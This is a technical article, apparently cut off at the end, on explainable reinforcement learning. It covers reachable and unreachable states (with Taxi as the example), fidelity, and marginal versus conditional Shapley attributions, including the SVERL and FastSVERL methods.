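# Explaining reinforcement-learning policies on states the environment cannot produce

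## Which states an environment can produce, and which ones explanations use

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns to make a sequence of decisions by trying actions and collecting rewards. Training produces a policy, a rule that selects an action based on the current situation. When a neural network computes that rule, nobody can simply read it off the network's weights, so explainable reinforcement learning tries to describe in other ways why an agent acts as it does. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) reviews more than 250 papers. Some methods draw a heat map over the image the agent sees. Others fit a small decision tree that imitates the policy, or look for the smallest change to a situation that would have changed the action.

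Many of these methods alter an input, for example by blurring part of an image or replacing one number with another, and observe how the policy responds. The environment may be unable to produce the altered input, in which case the response may have little to do with how the agent behaves. How much this weakens an explanation depends on the kind of input and on the claim the explanation is used to support.

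### States, policies and observations

The usual mathematical model of an agent and its environment is the Markov decision process. *Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL)* (Bekkemoen, 2023) defines it as a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function p(s′|s, a), a reward function r(s, a) and a discount factor that gives later rewards less weight. The transition function gives the probability that the environment moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action.

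A policy, written π, maps each state to an action or to probabilities over actions. Producing a trajectory, or rollout, begins with drawing a start state. The policy then picks an action, the environment draws the next state from the transition function, and these two steps repeat. The policy determines which states the agent visits among those that the start states and transition function make reachable. *Explore-Go* (Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues, 2024) defines the on-policy distribution as the proportion of time the policy spends in each state as the number of episodes grows without limit. "Visited distribution" is a plainer name for it.

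A state usually consists of several features, such as a car's position and speed. The policy may not receive those features directly. In a video game, the state is a list of the positions of the player and the enemies, while the policy network receives the rendered picture. This input is called the observation, and it typically has far more possible values than there are states. There are 2^100 (about 10^30) possible black-and-white pictures of 10 by 10 pixels, while a game displayed at that size may have a few hundred states. The network will output an action for every one of those pictures.

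### Four kinds of input

*Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee and colleagues, 2018) separates the states an agent could encounter from those it could not, in order to test whether trained agents generalise. A state is on-policy if the agent, following its own policy from a start state, encounters it with probability greater than a small threshold α. A state is reachable if some policy encounters it with probability greater than α. Off-policy states are the reachable states that are not on-policy, and unreachable states make up the rest of the state space S.

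The example is a small grid. The agent always starts on the same square and can move right, right and up, or right and down. Since every move goes right, no policy can reach the upper left corner, the lower left corner, or a patch at the lower left just beyond a wall. Squares that the agent could reach but that its own route misses are off-policy. The upper left corner is otherwise ordinary, and an agent placed there by hand can walk to the goal.

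Witty and colleagues include in S only states that the transition function covers. A random arrangement of pixels therefore lies outside S, and they would not expect any agent to do well on it. Here, "invalid input" means an input that the network accepts but that corresponds to no state of the environment, such as random pixels or a game frame with a blurred patch. The looser term "off-distribution" covers off-policy states, unreachable states and invalid inputs.

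Where to set α is a choice, and other researchers choose differently. Weltevrede and colleagues use no threshold and call a state reachable if some sequence of actions has a non-zero probability of ending in it. *MF-OML* (2024), a paper on games with very large populations, calls a state unreachable at a given time step if an agent choosing actions uniformly at random has zero probability of being there. With finitely many actions the two tests agree, because the random agent has some chance of taking any finite sequence of actions. Running the random agent to test reachability is impractical, though. With six actions, it would reach a state that requires 20 exact moves about once in 3.7 quadrillion attempts.

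*From Generative to Episodic* (2025) considers the highest probability with which any policy can reach a given state. If that probability is below ε/(SH²), where S here is the number of states and H is the length of an episode, a learner can ignore the state and still find a policy within ε of the best. Ignoring such states makes sense when training an agent, but less clearly when explaining one, because the rare state may be the crash that needs explaining.

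### Counting the states of Taxi

The toy problem Taxi is small enough for an exact count. A taxi drives around a 5-by-5 grid, picks up a passenger at one of four marked squares (Red, Green, Yellow and Blue) and delivers the passenger to another. Gymnasium's *Taxi*, the version in a widely used software library, describes a state by the taxi's position (25 values), the passenger's location (the four marked squares or inside the taxi, so 5 values) and the destination (4 values). That gives 25 × 5 × 4 = 500 encodings. The documentation counts 404 as reachable, which is easy to check:

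- The passenger waits at one marked square and wants to go to a different one: 25 × 4 × 3 = 300 states. Every episode starts in one of these, drawn uniformly.
- The passenger sits in the taxi: 25 × 4 = 100 states.
- The taxi and the passenger are both at the destination, right after a successful delivery: 4 states.

The remaining 96 encodings have the passenger at the destination while the taxi is on one of the 24 other squares. No episode contains them, because the passenger never starts at the destination and a delivery ends the episode. The agent takes no action after a delivery, so the policy acts in only 400 states.

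All 300 waiting states are start states, so every policy visits them (for any α below 1/300), and only the 100 states with the passenger aboard can be off-policy. One example is the state with the taxi in the bottom right corner, the passenger aboard, and Red, in the top left corner, as the destination. No shortest route from a pick-up square to Red passes through the bottom right corner, so a policy that takes shortest routes never reaches this state, although a worse policy would.

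The number of reachable states in this problem depends on how episodes start. In the original version, from *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2000), the passenger's location and destination are both random and may coincide, in which case the taxi must still pick the passenger up and put them down again. All 500 states can occur in that version. The version with 96 unreachable states has the same grid, driving and encoding, and differs only in how episodes begin. States are always unreachable relative to a particular set of starting states, and an agent may start from different states in deployment than in training.

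The simplest kind of learner, such as the Q-learning that Dietterich describes, keeps a table with a value for each action in each state. It fills the table arbitrarily at the start and corrects an entry only after the agent has taken that action in that state. An agent trained on Gymnasium's version therefore never corrects the entries for the 96 states. Its choices there depend only on the initial values, so an explanation that includes those states partly explains the initial values. A neural network instead extrapolates from neighbouring states, but training never tests that extrapolation against a reward.

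### What "valid" can mean

Three questions hide in the word "valid", and Taxi gives each of them a different answer.

A network can accept inputs that have no meaning in the environment. Gymnasium numbers the passenger's locations from 0 to 4, with Green as 1 and Yellow as 2. A network that takes this number as an input will also accept 1.5, even though no state of the environment has the passenger at 1.5.

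Gymnasium's Taxi environment encodes each state as a single number, ((row × 5 + column) × 5 + passenger) × 4 + destination. In state 22, the taxi is one square to the right of Red, the passenger is waiting at Red, and the destination is Yellow. State 20 is the same except that the destination is Red. Both describe sensible situations, but a policy can reach only state 22.

A policy may never visit a state even if that state is meaningful and reachable. For example, the loaded taxi can reach the bottom right corner, but a good policy never takes it there.

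An author who promises "valid" explanations may mean any of these or something else. *Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) studies altered states in which the agent would still do the same thing, and calls such a state valid if the policy does choose the same action in it. This definition leaves all three questions open.

### Where explanation methods get their states

| Source of the states | Inputs that can result |
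|---|---|
| Rollouts of the explained policy | on-policy |
| Rollouts of other policies, or of people | on-policy, off-policy |
| Replay buffer from training | on-policy, off-policy |
| Uniform sampling of all feature combinations | on-policy, off-policy, unreachable; invalid where the rules do not cover a combination |
| Editing the simulator's underlying state | on-policy, off-policy, unreachable |
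| Masking or mixing features | all four kinds |
| Generative model | all four kinds |
| Inversion from another space | all four kinds |

Rollouts are the safest source of states, but it matters which policy produced them. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018) introduced VIPER, an algorithm that fits a decision tree to a trained policy. In the first round, it collects states by running the original policy. In later rounds, it runs the latest tree, labels each state with the action the original policy would have taken, and adds the result to the training data, so the tree gets corrections in states its own mistakes lead to. All the states are reachable, but the original policy may never visit some of them. Witty and colleagues deliberately seek off-policy states by inserting random actions, starting from positions that a human player recorded, or starting midway through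 another agent's run.

Many algorithms learn from a replay buffer, a store of the agent's past steps. The agent was much worse when it recorded the early steps, so the states in the buffer can differ from those the finished policy visits. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains its explanation models on the states that the finished policy visits in the long run, but uses the buffer when further interaction is impractical. It then reweights the stored steps to correct for this difference, but the reweighting may work poorly if the buffer holds few of the states that the finished policy often visits.

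*Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (Terra, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) converts replay data into sentences about when the agent takes each action, then into rules that can be scored. It treats the stored actions as the ground truth about the policy, which is fine if the finished policy generated the data. If the data come from training, some stored actions are old mistakes or deliberate exploration, and a rule can score lower for correctly predicting what the finished agent would do.

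Uniform sampling over feature combinations can select states the environment cannot produce. In Taxi, 96 draws in 500 land on an unreachable state. Elashkin and Grumberg (2025), in *STACHE*, search the combinations systematically. Starting from one state, their algorithm changes one feature by one step at a time and maps the connected region in which the policy keeps choosing the same action. They note that the region ranges over the whole state space and may include states that no sequence of transitions leads to. They consider this an advantage because it lets them test the policy in situations that do not normally arise in play. In one example, the passenger is at Yellow and the destination is Green. Changing the destination to Yellow is a single step by their measure of distance, so the search immediately queries the policy on an unreachable state. They also report that a near-optimal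 agent keeps driving south across a region of 125 states, but this count does not separate states that can occur from states that cannot.

Masking replaces part of the input with a filler such as grey, blur or an average. Mixing takes some features from one state and the rest from another. Mixing does little harm in Taxi because every feature keeps a legal value, and if a method redraws the destination uniformly while the passenger waits, the destination matches the passenger's location one time in four. Filling in an average is worse because it can produce illegal values, such as a passenger location of 1.7. A generative model learns from examples to produce new states that look right, but the rules of the game may not allow them.

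*Counterfactual Explainer Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning Models Using Policy Distillation* (2023) gives a decent reason to use states from outside the rollouts. In a complex environment, the agent may rarely act near the boundary between one decision and another, so rules extracted from its ordinary behaviour will not show where that boundary is. The framework generates altered states close to the boundary and fits a decision tree to them. For a highway driving agent, it converts these states to times to collision. One of the resulting rules is to go right if the time to collision is below 7.34 on the left, 5.96 ahead and 9.64 on the right.

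Inverting that rule to recover a traffic scene would not give a unique answer. Six seconds to collision can mean a car 60 metres away closing at 10 metres a second, or one 120 metres away closing at 20. Whoever rebuilds the scene has to choose such values, and they may not fit together on one road. Editing the underlying state of a simulator avoids this problem because the simulator then renders a matching picture. Witty and colleagues did this with the game Amidar.

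### Faithfulness and fidelity

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what actually determines the policy's output. Fidelity is the measured rate at which an explanation, or a surrogate policy (a simpler model fitted to imitate the original), predicts the policy's action on a stated set of states. Bekkemoen compares several definitions and notes that the literature does not distinguish the two terms. Papers also define "fidelity" in different ways. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines it as the loss of performance when researchers remove the features or time steps that the explanation marked as critical. *Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* defines it as the probability that the policy would choose the actions leading to the altered state, which is close to the probability that the policy visits that state.

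Even when fidelity only means matching the policy's actions, a fidelity figure can't be interpreted without knowing which states it was measured on. If the evaluation draws state s with probability d(s), the fidelity of a surrogate g is the sum of d(s) over all states where g(s) = π(s). Suppose g matches the policy in at least one state and differs from it in at least one other. Its fidelity can then be anything from 0% to 100%, depending on how d divides its weight between the states where they match and the states where they differ.

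Less extreme choices of d also change fidelity a lot. If a policy visits only 50 of 1,000 states, each equally often, and a surrogate is right on all 50 and on half of the other 950, the surrogate's fidelity is 100% on the visited distribution and 52.5% under uniform sampling. The higher figure is relevant for predicting the agent in normal operation, and the lower one for predicting what happens after a disturbance, provided a disturbance could produce the extra states.

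Any measure of how far apart two policies are also depends on the states used to compare them. *Novel Policy Seeking with Constrained Optimization* (2020) defines such a distance over a chosen distribution of states, and restricts it to regions that policies from its own training algorithm can reach. Even with this restriction, the weight given to each state must still be chosen. *Multiple-policy Evaluation via Density Estimation* (2024) gives an example in which the start state leads to one of two states with probability ½ each, whatever the agent does. The best sampling plan for comparing two particular policies would put 80% of the weight on one of these states and 20% on the other, a mixture that no policy can produce even though both states are reachable.

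Elashkin and Grumberg claim 100% fidelity for their regions, and in a sense this must be correct, because the search queries the policy itself in every state rather than an imitation of it. But the claim concerns the policy as a function on all combinations of features, and doesn't establish how much of a region the agent will ever visit.

An explanation can also be wrong despite having high fidelity on visited states. Weltevrede and colleagues built a cross-shaped grid with the goal in the centre and four training tasks, each with a different starting position and background colour. Along the best routes, the colour perfectly predicts the right action. "The agent goes by its position" and "the agent goes by the colour" therefore both have 100% fidelity on the states that an optimal agent visits, even though they disagree about what determines the action. The difference matters in practice,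 because agents trained mainly on those states did not generalise to new colours, while agents trained on all reachable states did.

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026), on robot policies that write out reasoning before they act, makes a related distinction between behavioural and mechanistic faithfulness. Behavioural faithfulness can be assessed from observed traces. Mechanistic faithfulness requires that the reasoning mediates the choice of action, which takes interventions to establish. In the cross-shaped grid, the intervention is to show one task's colour on another task's arm. This grid has shortcuts between the tips of the arms, so an agent can carry its colour over to another arm, and an off-policy state is enough to tell the two explanations apart. Without the shortcuts, and with episodes ending at the centre, no policy could produce that combination, so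 finding out which feature the agent uses would require building a state that the environment cannot produce.

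## Theory: how feature attributions come to depend on impossible states

In the cross-shaped grid, position and background colour predicted an optimal agent's actions equally well. Feature attribution tries to determine which of them the agent relied on by giving each feature of a state a share of the credit for the policy's action. Many attribution methods calculate these shares as Shapley values, which requires knowing how the policy would respond if some features were unknown. Whether impossible states affect the result depends on how the method fills in the unknown features.

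### Shapley values

Lloyd Shapley proposed his value in 1953 as a fair way to divide a team's earnings among its members. A member's Shapley value is the average amount by which their arrival raises the earnings when members join one at a time in random order. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) illustrates this with a parliament of 100 seats in which two parties hold 49 seats each and a third holds 2. Any two parties can pass a law together but none can alone, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3.

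For n players, write v(K) for what a group K earns on its own. The value of player i is

φᵢ = Σ_K [ |K|! (n − |K| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(K ∪ {i}) − v(K) ]

where the sum runs over every group K that does not contain i, including the empty group ∅. The fraction is the proportion of orderings in which exactly the members of K arrive before i.

Shapley proved that this is the only division that satisfies all four of these axioms. The shares add up to the difference between what the whole team earns and what the empty group earns (efficiency). If two games combine into one, the shares combine in the same proportions (linearity). Players who always add the same amount as each other get equal shares (symmetry), and a player who never adds anything gets nothing (nullity).

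To explain a policy, researchers treat the features of a state as the players and the probability of an action as the earnings. Then v(K) is the probability of that action when only the features in K are known. But a policy network needs a value for every feature, so researchers have to choose how to define v(K) when some features are unknown. The axioms don't settle this choice, because the Shapley values of any v satisfy them.

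### Two ways to fill in unknown features

Let s be the state to explain, s_K the values of its known features, p the visited distribution, and π(s) the probability of the action in question. Marginal attribution takes the unknown features from another visited state s′, drawn without regard to the known features:

v(K) = Σ_s′ p(s′) π(known features from s, the rest from s′)

Conditional attribution draws s′ only from visited states that share the known features with s:

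v(K) = Σ_s′ p(s′ | s_K) π(s′)

The marginal formula combines features from two states, and the combined state may never occur. The conditional formula evaluates the policy only on states that the agent visits. If the features are independent, the two formulas agree. Researchers who study classifiers call the marginal approach "off-manifold" and the conditional one "on-manifold", where the data manifold is the set of inputs consistent with the data.

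### Two sensors on one door

Suppose an agent has two sensors on the same door, and each reads 1 when the door is open and 0 when it is closed. The sensors always agree, so the only states are (0,0) and (1,1), which the agent visits equally often. The agent goes right exactly when the door is open. Its network also outputs a probability of going right for the impossible states, c for (1,0) and d for (0,1).

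How much credit does sensor 1 deserve for the agent going right at (1,1)? With two features there are two orderings, so its Shapley value is the average of v({1}) − v(∅) and v({1,2}) − v({2}). Marginal attribution calculates the four terms as follows:

- With nothing known, it draws a whole visited state, so v(∅) = 1/2.
- With only sensor 1 known, it keeps the 1 and takes sensor 2's reading from a random visited state. This gives (1,1) or (1,0) with equal probability, so v({1}) = (1 + c)/2.
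- With only sensor 2 known, it gets (1,1) or (0,1), so v({2}) = (1 + d)/2.
- With both known, v({1,2}) = 1.

The marginal value of sensor 1 is therefore

½ [(1 + c)/2 − 1/2] + ½ [1 − (1 + d)/2] = (1 + c − d)/4

which can be anything from 0 to 0.5. In the conditional calculation, the only visited state in which sensor 1 reads 1 is (1,1), so v({1}) = 1, and v({2}) = 1 for the same reason. Sensor 1 gets ½ (1 − 1/2) + ½ (1 − 1) = 0.25, whatever c and d are.

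| What the network does when the sensors disagree | c | d | Marginal, sensor 1 | Marginal, sensor 2 | Conditional, each sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows sensor 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Follows sensor 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Goes right only if both read 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Goes right if either reads 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

All four networks behave identically in every state that can occur. Marginal attribution gives three different explanations for them. It gives "both" and "either" the same explanation because it depends only on the difference between c and d.

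The problem grows quickly with the number of features. With 20 sensors on the door, 1,048,574 of the 1,048,576 combinations of readings are impossible, and the marginal values at the all-ones state depend on the network's output for every impossible combination.

Most environments are less extreme. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* uses a gridworld where x is 1 or 2 and y runs from 1 to 4, with square (1,2) missing. Episodes start at (1,1) or (2,1) with equal probability and end in the top row. The best policy moves East from (1,1) and North from everywhere else, so it makes 1/7 of its decisions at (1,1) and 2/7 at each of (2,1), (2,2) and (2,3).

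To explain the move East at (1,1), marginal attribution combines x = 1 with values of y from other visited states, and two draws in seven land on the missing square. Let u be the probability that the network moves East there. As u goes from 0 to 1, the credit for x, (4 + u)/7, rises from 0.57 to 0.71, and the credit for y, (2 − u)/7, falls from 0.29 to 0.14. Conditional attribution gives 0.76 to x and 0.10 to y for every u. In this example, the network's behavior on the missing square can double the marginal credit for y, but x always gets more credit than y.

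### The same behaviour with different explanations

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, describe a family of models that all behave the same way on real data. If d hidden variables generate n features with little noise, the features satisfy n − d constraints, such as x₁ − x₂ = 0 for the two sensors. Adding a multiple of a constraint to one of the model's inputs changes nothing on real data, because the constraint equals zero there. For example, subtracting x₁ − x₂ from the first input turns a network that follows sensor 1 into one that follows sensor 2. With n inputs and n − d constraints, the family has n(n − d) dimensions. Conditional attribution gives every model in it the same explanation, while marginal attribution generally does not.

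This lets a model's owner choose its explanation. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) attacked two popular explanation tools. LIME fits a simple model to a network's responses on altered copies of an input, and SHAP is a Python package that approximates Shapley values. The attack changes a model's outputs only on unrealistic inputs, so a biased model stays biased on real people while its explanation looks harmless. Checking the model's accuracy on test data may not reveal the change. *SHLIME* (2025) is an attempt to foil such attacks.

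Frye and colleagues trained a neural network to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000, then fine-tuned it with a penalty for depending on the person's sex. The fine-tuned network made the same prediction as the original for 98.5% of the data, but the average marginal value for sex fell to zero. The conditional values were similar for both networks.

That zero may be accurate about the network's inputs. The fine-tuned network could have stopped using the column for sex and started inferring sex from other columns. In the door example, the marginal value of sensor 1 reaches zero only if c = 0 and d = 1, which means the network ignores sensor 1. But even an accurate zero isn't evidence of fair treatment, since nearly everyone gets the same decision as before.

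A different objection is that averaging a network's outputs over impossible inputs, which it was never trained on, is not a controlled test of what the network uses. Frye and colleagues describe this as garbage in, garbage out, and credit Hooker and Mentch with documenting it earlier.

They also measured how often the problem leads to wrong explanations. They generated 10,000 points with 20 features each. In 99% of the points, all the features were noisy readings of one hidden 0 or 1. In the remaining 1%, the outliers, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. An outlier detector classified every point correctly. Since the first five features make an outlier unusual, the researchers counted an explanation as wrong if those features did not get the five largest attributions. About a quarter of the marginal explanations were wrong with minimal noise, and two thirds at the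 highest noise level. Conditional explanations were wrong far less often at every noise level.

This happened because the method spliced features from points whose hidden value is 0 with features from points whose hidden value is 1, creating new outliers that the detector flagged. This is good evidence that marginal values can mislead people about why a point is unusual. It is weaker evidence about what the detector uses, because the researchers defined a correct explanation by how they generated the data, and a detector could reach perfect accuracy while relying on some of the 20 features more than others.

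### Credit for features the policy never uses

Conditional attribution can give credit to a feature the model does not use. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, and Sundararajan and Najmi defend marginal attribution because it always gives such a feature zero. For example, if the agent follows sensor 1 and its network ignores sensor 2, sensor 2 still gets a conditional value of 0.25, half of the total credit.

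Redundant features make this worse. Suppose an engineer adds a third sensor on the same door and the network ignores that one too. Any one reading determines the action, so each sensor gets a conditional value of 0.5/3, or about 0.17. Sensor 1's conditional value has dropped by a third although the agent uses it exactly as before, while its marginal value is still 0.5.

The nullity axiom doesn't rule this out, because it applies to the game v, not the network. In the conditional game, learning sensor 2's reading changes v, so sensor 2 is not a null player. Both kinds of attribution satisfy Shapley's axioms for their own v, and the dispute is about which v to use.

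Chen and colleagues (2020) describe the choice as one between being true to the model and true to the data. In the door example, the choice matters if the wire to sensor 2 comes loose and the sensor reads 0 while the door is open, producing the state (1,0), which never occurred before. An agent that follows sensor 1 still goes right, as the marginal values of 0.5 and 0 suggest. An engineer who relied on the conditional values would think that both sensors needed equal protection.

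Now suppose the wiring is fine and a bystander who can see only sensor 2 wants to predict what the agent will do. Seeing a 1 raises the probability that the agent goes right from 0.5 to 1. Conditional attribution captures this, but marginal attribution gives sensor 2 a value of zero, which would suggest that the reading doesn't help the bystander.

If the sensors cannot disagree, for example because the two features are copies of the same number in memory, the agent's behavior cannot reveal which one it follows. The marginal values still describe the network, but c and d reflect its initial weights and how it extrapolates, as in Taxi's unreachable states. Two agents with identical experience could therefore get different marginal explanations.

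Frye and colleagues show that conditional attributions can reflect the data rather than the model. As a classifier's predicted probabilities approach the true ones, v(K) approaches the true probability of the label given the features in K. In the limit, the attributions measure how informative each feature is in the data, and any other perfect classifier would get the same values. To check this, they trained a random forest on survey data to predict LSD use from use of ten other drugs. They then trained 1,024 forests, one for every subset of the ten features. The average gain in accuracy from adding each feature agreed with the conditional values of the original forest.

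That agreement is more reassuring for someone studying drug use than for someone studying how one particular forest works, because retraining produces new forests that may use the features differently.

Marginal attribution is aimed at the right question for testing faithfulness, but it relies on unreliable data. If a fault or disturbance could produce particular states, it is better to query the policy on those states and report its outputs. In the door example, c and d together are more informative than (1 + c − d)/4. A related approach looks for sufficient feature sets, which guarantee the action in every allowed state. On the causal side of the argument, *cc-Shapley* (2026) holds that measuring the importance of several features together requires causal context.

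### Rare states and estimated conditions

*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (Yeh, Lee and colleagues, 2022) argues that people can also manipulate conditional attribution, even when it is calculated exactly, by changing a model where data are scarce. This is consistent with the door example, where c and d had no effect because (1,0) and (0,1) had a probability of exactly zero. States that are merely rare can affect the attribution.

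Suppose sensor 2 sometimes fails, and the agent spends 98% of its time in (0,0), 1% in (1,1) and 1% in (1,0). When we explain the policy at (1,1), knowing only that sensor 1 reads 1 leaves (1,1) and (1,0) equally likely, so v({1}) = (1 + c)/2. The conditional value of sensor 1 is then 0.245(1 + c). The policy's owner can raise this value from 0.245 to 0.49 by changing c from 0 to 1, which changes the policy's output only in (1,0), where the agent spends 1% of its time.

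This kind of manipulation is limited, because changing the policy in states with a total probability of δ can shift a conditional v(K) at state s by at most δ/p(s). Explanations are therefore fairly safe for common states but not for rare ones, such as crashes.

Yeh and colleagues also criticise methods for estimating conditional values. The obvious estimate averages the model's output over the stored examples that match the known features exactly. If every feature is a continuous measurement, such as speed to many decimal places, no two examples share a value. Then v(K) equals the model's full output for every non-empty K, so each of the n features gets exactly 1/n of the credit whatever the model, and only the total differs between models.

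Frye and colleagues proposed two alternatives. One trains a second network to predict the model's output from partly hidden inputs. Yeh and colleagues prove that if this network fits a finite dataset perfectly, it reproduces the exact-match estimate and its faults. Strong regularisation, which discourages a network from memorising examples, can prevent this. The other alternative uses a generative model to sample the missing features, but its samples may not keep the known features at their given values. Sampling with correct weights avoids that problem but takes 10 to 100 times as much computation as most other methods.

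Yeh and colleagues offer an alternative, Joint Baseline Shapley, whose value function depends on both the model's output and the density of the data. They list properties such a function should have, including robustness to changes where data are scarce, and prove that only this function has them all. The method also takes little enough compute to use on images. However, the uniqueness proof is a reason to use the method only if one accepts the listed properties. Joint Baseline Shapley does not satisfy the earlier axioms of Sundararajan and Najmi, so someone who prefers those axioms has no reason to switch.

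### Shapley values for a policy that moves through an environment

In reinforcement learning, the policy influences which states occur, so the data depend on the agent being explained. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) introduced a framework called SVERL that takes this into account. SVERL uses the conditional formula with the distribution of non-terminal states the agent visits, called the steady-state distribution, p^π. It fills in the unknown features using the conditional steady-state distribution, p^π(s′ | s_K).

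Beechey and colleagues (2025) consider other definitions of v(K). One option is to train a new agent for each subset of features, but training may not converge when the agent cannot observe the full state. If the original agent was mediocre, the new one may also behave differently for reasons unrelated to the missing features. Another option is to replace unknown features with a placeholder value, but an agent that never encountered the placeholder in training has not learned to treat it as "unknown".

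Their main argument for the conditional average is that, among all policies that use only the features in K, it has the smallest expected squared difference from π in the probability of the action (Proposition 16). If m is the average of π over the states that match the known values, a policy that gives g instead has a mean squared error equal to that of m plus (g − m)², so m is always at least as good. If the agent follows sensor 2 and only sensor 1 is known, the conditional average predicts the action perfectly, while the marginal average is 0.5 whether the door is open or closed, with a mean squared error of 0.25.

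Proposition 16 is correct but narrower than it may sound. Its expectation is over states the agent visits, so it identifies how someone with partial information could best imitate the agent in normal operation. It does not establish what the agent would do if it lost a sensor.

Beechey and colleagues argue against marginal attribution on the ground that a change in behaviour is uninterpretable if measuring it required querying the policy on an undefined state. Marginal attribution has the advantage of giving zero to unused features, but they play this down, arguing that neural networks tend to use every feature at least slightly. This second argument seems weaker, because a feature that the network barely uses can have a marginal value close to zero and a large conditional value, and the size of that gap matters more than whether the marginal value is exactly zero. They still allow users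 to choose the marginal form within SVERL, provided those users understand what it assumes. SILVER and ReShap, two methods for building surrogate policies, also use the conditional form.

### Behaviour, outcomes and predictions

SVERL separates three things an attribution might explain. Behaviour is the probability of an action. An outcome is a consequence of acting, usually the expected return (the expected sum of future rewards). A prediction is an estimate of that return by the agent or an observer.

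In the example from the 2025 paper, a self-driving car follows road signs that show a direction and a distance. At the first junction the sign shows right and 10 miles, and at the second it shows left and 2 miles. Each action costs 1, and reaching the destination earns 10. Both turns at the first junction lead to routes of equal length, but a wrong turn at the second takes the car off the map and ends the episode. These are the conditional values, which are the same for direction and distance:

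| Junction | Behaviour (the turn taken) | Outcome | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (right, 10 miles) | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Second (left, 2 miles) | 0.25 | 2.5 | 0.25 |

The behaviour column matches the door example because each feature alone reveals the correct turn. For the outcome at the second junction, a fully informed car has an expected return of 9. An uninformed car guesses and gets 9 or −1 with equal probability, which averages 4, so the two features share a credit of 5. At the first junction, a wrong guess does not lower the return. For the predictions, the true returns are 8 at the first junction and 9 at the second. An uninformed observer would guess 8.5, so each feature lowers the estimate by 0.25 at the first junction and raises it by 0.25 at the second.

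If the car actually ignores the distance and guesses whenever it can't see the arrow, direction should get all 0.5 of the behaviour credit. Beechey and colleagues also work through this case and conclude that the explanation depends critically on the assumed behaviour under partial information.

Outcome explanations leave the distribution of states the agent normally visits in a way that behaviour explanations do not. Calculating one involves having the agent act on partial information in the state being explained and follow its normal policy everywhere else. A poorly informed action may take the agent somewhere it would never normally go, such as off the map. But the environment's transition function produces every later state, so if the agent starts from a reachable state, the later states may be off-policy but are always reachable and valid.

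Beechey and colleagues say that earlier work often confused the three targets. They list three studies, two on emergency control of power grids and one on traffic signals, that applied the SHAP package to an agent's value function, its estimate of future return. Values calculated this way explain the agent's predictions, but people could easily misread them as explaining its behaviour. For example, an optimal agent playing noughts and crosses against a perfect opponent always draws, so every prediction is zero and every square gets zero credit. The outcome explanation instead gives the most credit to the two opposing marks that the agent must block.

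Seven other studies applied SHAP to the action that a policy outputs. Averaging these outputs makes no sense if the actions are categories with arbitrary numbers. For example, the average of action 0 (south) and action 2 (east) is 1, which might mean north. SVERL avoids this by averaging probabilities. One further study used action probabilities but did not specify the distribution from which it drew the missing features. The 2023 paper by Beechey and colleagues points out that all eight studies also inherited SHAP's marginal form and its assumption that features are independent.

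The results are still easy to misread. The 2023 paper mistakenly swapped the contributions of the x and y coordinates when interpreting its own Taxi example, an error corrected in 2025. The work also warns that Shapley values do not reveal causes or an agent's internal reasoning. Averaging doesn't provide an easy summary either, because every feature's behaviour values average to zero over the visited distribution. In the door example, sensor 1 gets 0.25 for going right when the door is open and −0.25 when it is closed.

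### Learning the values with FastSVERL

An exact calculation covers every subset of the n features and every state, so the computation required grows with 2ⁿ times the number of states. Beechey and colleagues did this calculation for a small version of Minesweeper with 16 features and about 175,000 states. For larger problems, *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* introduced FastSVERL, which trains neural networks to estimate the Shapley values.

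To explain behaviour, FastSVERL first trains a network to estimate v(K). It takes a state that the agent visited, masks a random set of features with a value that never occurs in the environment, and trains the network to predict the policy's action probability for the original state. The network cannot distinguish states that differ only in masked features, so its best prediction is the average probability over those states, which is the conditional v(K). The masked inputs are invalid, but FastSVERL gives them only to the explanation network and evaluates the policy only on complete states that the agent visited.

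A second network learns the Shapley values by minimising the squared difference between v(K) − v(∅) and the sum of its values for the features in K, with suitable weights on the subsets. A correction then adds the same amount to every value so that they have the correct sum. In the door example, knowing either sensor raises v from 0.5 to 1, so without the correction the network learns 0.5 for each. These values sum to 1 instead of 0.5, so the correction subtracts 0.25 from each, which gives the exact Shapley values of 0.25.

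The paper proves that with sufficiently flexible networks and perfect training, this procedure recovers the exact values for every state the policy visits with non-zero probability. There is no guarantee for any other state. The trained network would still output numbers for an off-policy state, but those numbers would themselves be extrapolations.

The researchers tested accuracy on versions of Mastermind, the code-breaking game. In the smallest version, with 8 features and 53 states, the networks' mean squared error fell below 0.01, which means a typical error of up to 0.1. That is not negligible, because the eight features share a behaviour credit of at most 1. Errors in the first network also carried over to the second. The largest version in which the team could check behaviour and prediction values exactly had 15 features and over 100,000 states.

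FastSVERL was also trained on games with up to 36 features and at least 280 billion states. Training settled after roughly a million updates for the first network and 700,000 for the second, and these numbers barely changed with the size of the game. This shows that training is practical in large games, but not that the values are accurate, because the second network learns to match the first one's estimates, whether or not those are right.

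A variant does without the first network. Whenever it needs v(K), it picks a random visited state that matches the known features and uses the policy's action probability in that state. Each estimate is noisy but correct on average. In the smallest Mastermind game, this variant halved the total training time and matched the accuracy of training with exact values of v(K).

### Explaining an agent from old data

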